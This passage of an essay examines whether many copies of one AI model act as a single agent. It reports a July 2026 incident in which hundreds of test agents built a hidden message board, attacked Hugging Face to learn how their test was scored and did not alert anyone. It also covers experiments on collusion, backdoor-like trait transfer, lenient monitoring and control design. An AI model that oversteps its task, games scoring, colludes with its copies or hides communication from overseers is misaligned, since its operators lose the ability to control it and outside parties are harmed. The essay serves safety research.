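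Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, defended this kind of reasoning in the 1980s and called it superrationality. Many decision theorists reject it because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. For safety, how training has disposed a model to choose matters more than who is right. The argument also works only when the copies recognise that they are in the same position, and a copy doing a job is in a different position from a copy inspecting the work.

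Some of the correlation also appears between different models. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models from many developers. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A company that uses a rival developer's model for a second opinion therefore gets a less independent opinion than the different brand name suggests.

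### Why they might act as many

Identical copies can work against each other if their instructions conflict, for example when they serve opposite sides in a lawsuit. A developer can do this deliberately by telling one copy to write a program and another to break it.

Memory makes the copies differ more. Shulman expected emulated workers to stay loyal because their employers would keep resetting them to the same saved state. That safeguard doesn't apply to an agent that runs for weeks and keeps notes, because it accumulates its own projects, contacts and unfinished tasks.

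Further training can make copies diverge even faster. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. The resulting model gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model did not. If a company adapts one model for a hundred customers, the copies may no longer share a single character.

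Developers can also ask copies to check one another. Anthropic wants Claude to monitor other models, including its own copies and successors, without special leniency, and to refuse to join them in rogue behaviour. It reasons that a group of agents can be trusted only as far as its members are willing to check one another. It also notes that people who seized power illegitimately have usually needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, and it wants Claude to refuse to cooperate, as a soldier or official might.

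People refuse a dictator's orders one by one, for different reasons, and he can't tell in advance how many will. Copies of an AI will tend to refuse together or obey together, even if each is trained to act as an independent conscience. If the refusal is reliable, the dictator loses the whole army at once, but if some wording of the order gets around it, he gets the whole army.

### Seven hundred agents in July 2026

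The largest piece of evidence comes from an accident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how this happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Cotra wrote the story about Alex. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

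OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone, and some had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. Some agents found traces of the others in software they all used, and set up an improvised message board there. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 took part in the attack, mostly to try to find out how the test was scored.

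Some of their behaviour looks like that of a single agent. Agents often understood messages so terse that an outsider would have needed a page of explanation. Wijk and colleagues think this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models. Some also risked failing their own task to gain information for the group. One, whose own chances were already poor, called its sacrifice "rational". The investigators noticed no agents free-riding on the others' work. Shulman expected self-sacrifice from his superorganisms, and these agents showed some of it even though nobody had selected them for it.

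Other behaviour looks like that of an organisation with many members. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents developed rules for claiming jobs, asking others to wait and vetoing plans, though they sometimes broke these rules. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically to prove who had written them, which a single mind would not need to do. At least one agent tried to delay a sacrifice it had promised, and another pressed it to keep its word.

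Agents also behaved similarly without coordinating. Two agents separately came up with the idea of a personal mailbox about five hours apart, and the investigators think the second had not seen the first one's attempt. An observer who saw only the two mailboxes might have inferred a common plan.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it. The overall share was lower, at 700 of 1,200 agents, or 58 per cent, which makes the group look divided. But at most about 50 of the 500 agents that never took part were among those 533. Most of the others had probably finished before the attack or arrived too late for it.

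The tens of thousands of agents that never found the board would not necessarily have joined at the same rate as those that did. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to take part if they had more time to reason. Agents with identical parameters therefore behaved differently depending on how hard their task was and how long they could work on it. Nobody knows what an agent with an easy task would have done if someone had shown it the board.

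Few agents dissented. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher under false pretences, and the proposing agent complied. Many others noted that the attack was outside their task and carried on. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did, whereas a conspiracy of 700 people would probably have produced an informer. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1 per cent chance of raising the alarm, the chance of all of them staying silent would have been about six in a million.

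The incident gives much weaker evidence of a shared goal that went beyond the test. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group. The agents had similar aims because OpenAI gave them similar tasks. An agent can join such a project without wanting power over anyone, but the project may still do serious damage.

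Training had also encouraged the July agents to work together. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, models learned to improvise their own channels when the tool was absent, and training rewarded them for it. In one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. The July agents are therefore good evidence that a company can accidentally teach copies to band together, but weak evidence that they do so naturally.

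The agents in the attack cooperated without all sharing the same parameters. About 95 per cent ran an unreleased research model and about 5 per cent ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale. One company trained both, so the incident doesn't show whether models from rival companies would cooperate, as Karnofsky's reply about the balance of power requires.

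OpenAI also found, in preliminary experiments, that its usual product instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. But suppose a million copies face a situation in which half would break in without those instructions and software. A hundredfold reduction would still leave 5,000 copies that break in.

The investigation itself ran into the problem of using copies to check copies. The transcripts were far too long to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, do most of the analysis. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to say clearly that an agent had been deceptive, and a second Sol agent, asked to review this, said the first might have overstated the concern. The investigators found no sign of deliberate lying but could not rule it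 out. Their account of motives is less reliable than their counts of messages.

Cotra, speaking for herself on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. One reader had a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to finish a task and found communication and concealment useful. That fits the motives the investigators recorded, but it is only partly reassuring, because Cotra's Alex also starts out by trying very hard to score well.

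### Experiments on copies of one model

Controlled experiments have been much smaller and have mostly tested harmless kinds of cooperation. In a 2025 study, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli put between 24 and 200 copies of a model into a group and repeatedly paired them at random. Each member of a pair picked a name from a list, and both gained points if they picked the same one. Each copy had a record of only its own recent rounds and no indication that it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on one name, and sometimes favoured particular names even though single copies had shown no preference for them. So copies can form a convention without a leader, at least when agreement is rewarded and cheating brings no benefit.

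In December 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested copies that had a reason to cheat. Twelve copies of one model took turns deciding how much of their money to give away, and each recipient got twice the amount given. Everyone did best if everyone gave, but each copy could save money by keeping its own. After each of ten generations, the most successful half survived and newcomers could learn from their strategies. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over time, while copies of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did much worse. The GPT-4o copies failed to cooperate even though they were identical. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

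Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found a way for one copy's preferences to spread to another. In July 2025 they made a model prefer owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The lists never mentioned animals, but the share of the copy's answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12 per cent to about 60 per cent. The effect did not appear when the two models started from different base models. Reading the numbers without being trained on them was not enough, so the result applies to companies that train new models on the output of old ones. Such a company could pass on an unwanted goal through text that looks harmless on inspection.

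Anthropic informally tested supervision in 2025, when it had Claude run a small shop in its offices. Claude lost money by being too generous to customers, so Anthropic added a second Claude as chief executive to impose discipline. The chief executive turned down more than 100 requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. Both copies had been trained to be helpful, and the supervisor seems to have had the same weakness as the shopkeeper, so the approvals need not be a sign of collusion.

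Together, the experiments suggest that cooperation among copies depends on the model and the incentives. None of them gave copies a chance to take real power, and none compared groups of copies with groups of different models on the same dangerous task.

### One power or several

A population of copies can resemble one power in some respects and several in others, and each combination calls for different precautions.

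| What the copies have in common | What they resemble | Safeguards that help | Safeguards that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits and blind spots | many workers with the same fault | different models as reviewers, gradual release, a quick fix for every copy | a vote among the copies |
| An unwanted goal, but no contact | a scattered opposition | examining the model's internal workings, retraining it | cutting off messages |
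| Contact, with goals that come from their tasks | a firm, or sometimes a gang | isolation, monitoring of messages, solvable tasks | testing one copy alone |
| An unwanted goal and contact | one agent | controls that don't rely on the copies, limits on what the whole population can reach | copies guarding copies |

The July agents belong mainly in the third row. They acted together for several days but did not form a singleton, because people could still stop them. Many of their runs ended at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Copies in the fourth row would form a singleton only if nobody was left who could stop them.

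A multipolar world requires AIs with separate loyalties, which need not depend on which model they run on. When copies of one model faithfully serve rival companies, there are as many powers as companies, even though the copies share the same parameters. Having two suppliers gives no protection if their models would join forces. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario behave well in their separate jobs until they see a chance to win together, so a world that usually looks multipolar might not stay that way in a crisis.

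The answer determines whether adding more AI makes people safer. If the copies have separate loyalties, a million of them can monitor a million others, and copies working for one customer will help expose misconduct by copies working for another. If they act as one agent, each copy added as a guard could collude with the copies it monitors. In that case, a cautious developer would use a different model as the guard and keep some controls that don't depend on AI judgement, such as a cap on how many agents can run or a network that physically cannot reach the outside world.

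Similarity among the copies also has some advantages for people. A developer who finds a dangerous disposition in one copy has found it in every copy and can correct them all with one update, whereas an employer who finds that one clerk takes bribes learns little about the others. Variety among the copies would protect against a failure shared by all of them, but inspecting one copy would then reveal less about the rest. Developers who want both benefits might run a handful of well-studied models instead of one model or a thousand slightly different ones.

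### What would settle the question

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says an investigation of an incident like the one in July should establish, among other things, whether instances colluded, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. The August investigation covered collaboration in detail, but not how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

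Experiments could answer part of this question. Researchers could give groups of 100 agents the same task in a sealed environment and change one thing at a time: whether the agents run the same model, whether their instructions conflict, whether they can exchange messages, and whether the task has an honest solution. If groups running one model break the rules together more often than mixed groups do, shared parameters are part of the cause. If the misconduct disappears when the task can be solved honestly, the agents' goals probably came from the task.

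A separate test could measure leniency between copies. Researchers would plant the same sabotage in many pieces of work, tell the reviewing model that a copy of itself had produced half of them, and compare how often it reported the sabotage in each half. About 200 trials per half would usually be enough to distinguish a reporting rate of 90 per cent from one of 80 per cent. Developers would have to repeat the test for every new model, since OpenAI's experience suggests that a change in training can alter how agents treat one another. A model that detected the test might also report its copies more often than it would in real work.

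Any such experiment should give the agents an obvious way to alert a person. In July, few agents thought of alerting anyone. Some of those saw no easy way to do it, and others decided it was not their job. It is therefore unclear whether all 1,200 stayed silent out of loyalty to one another or because they had nobody to tell.
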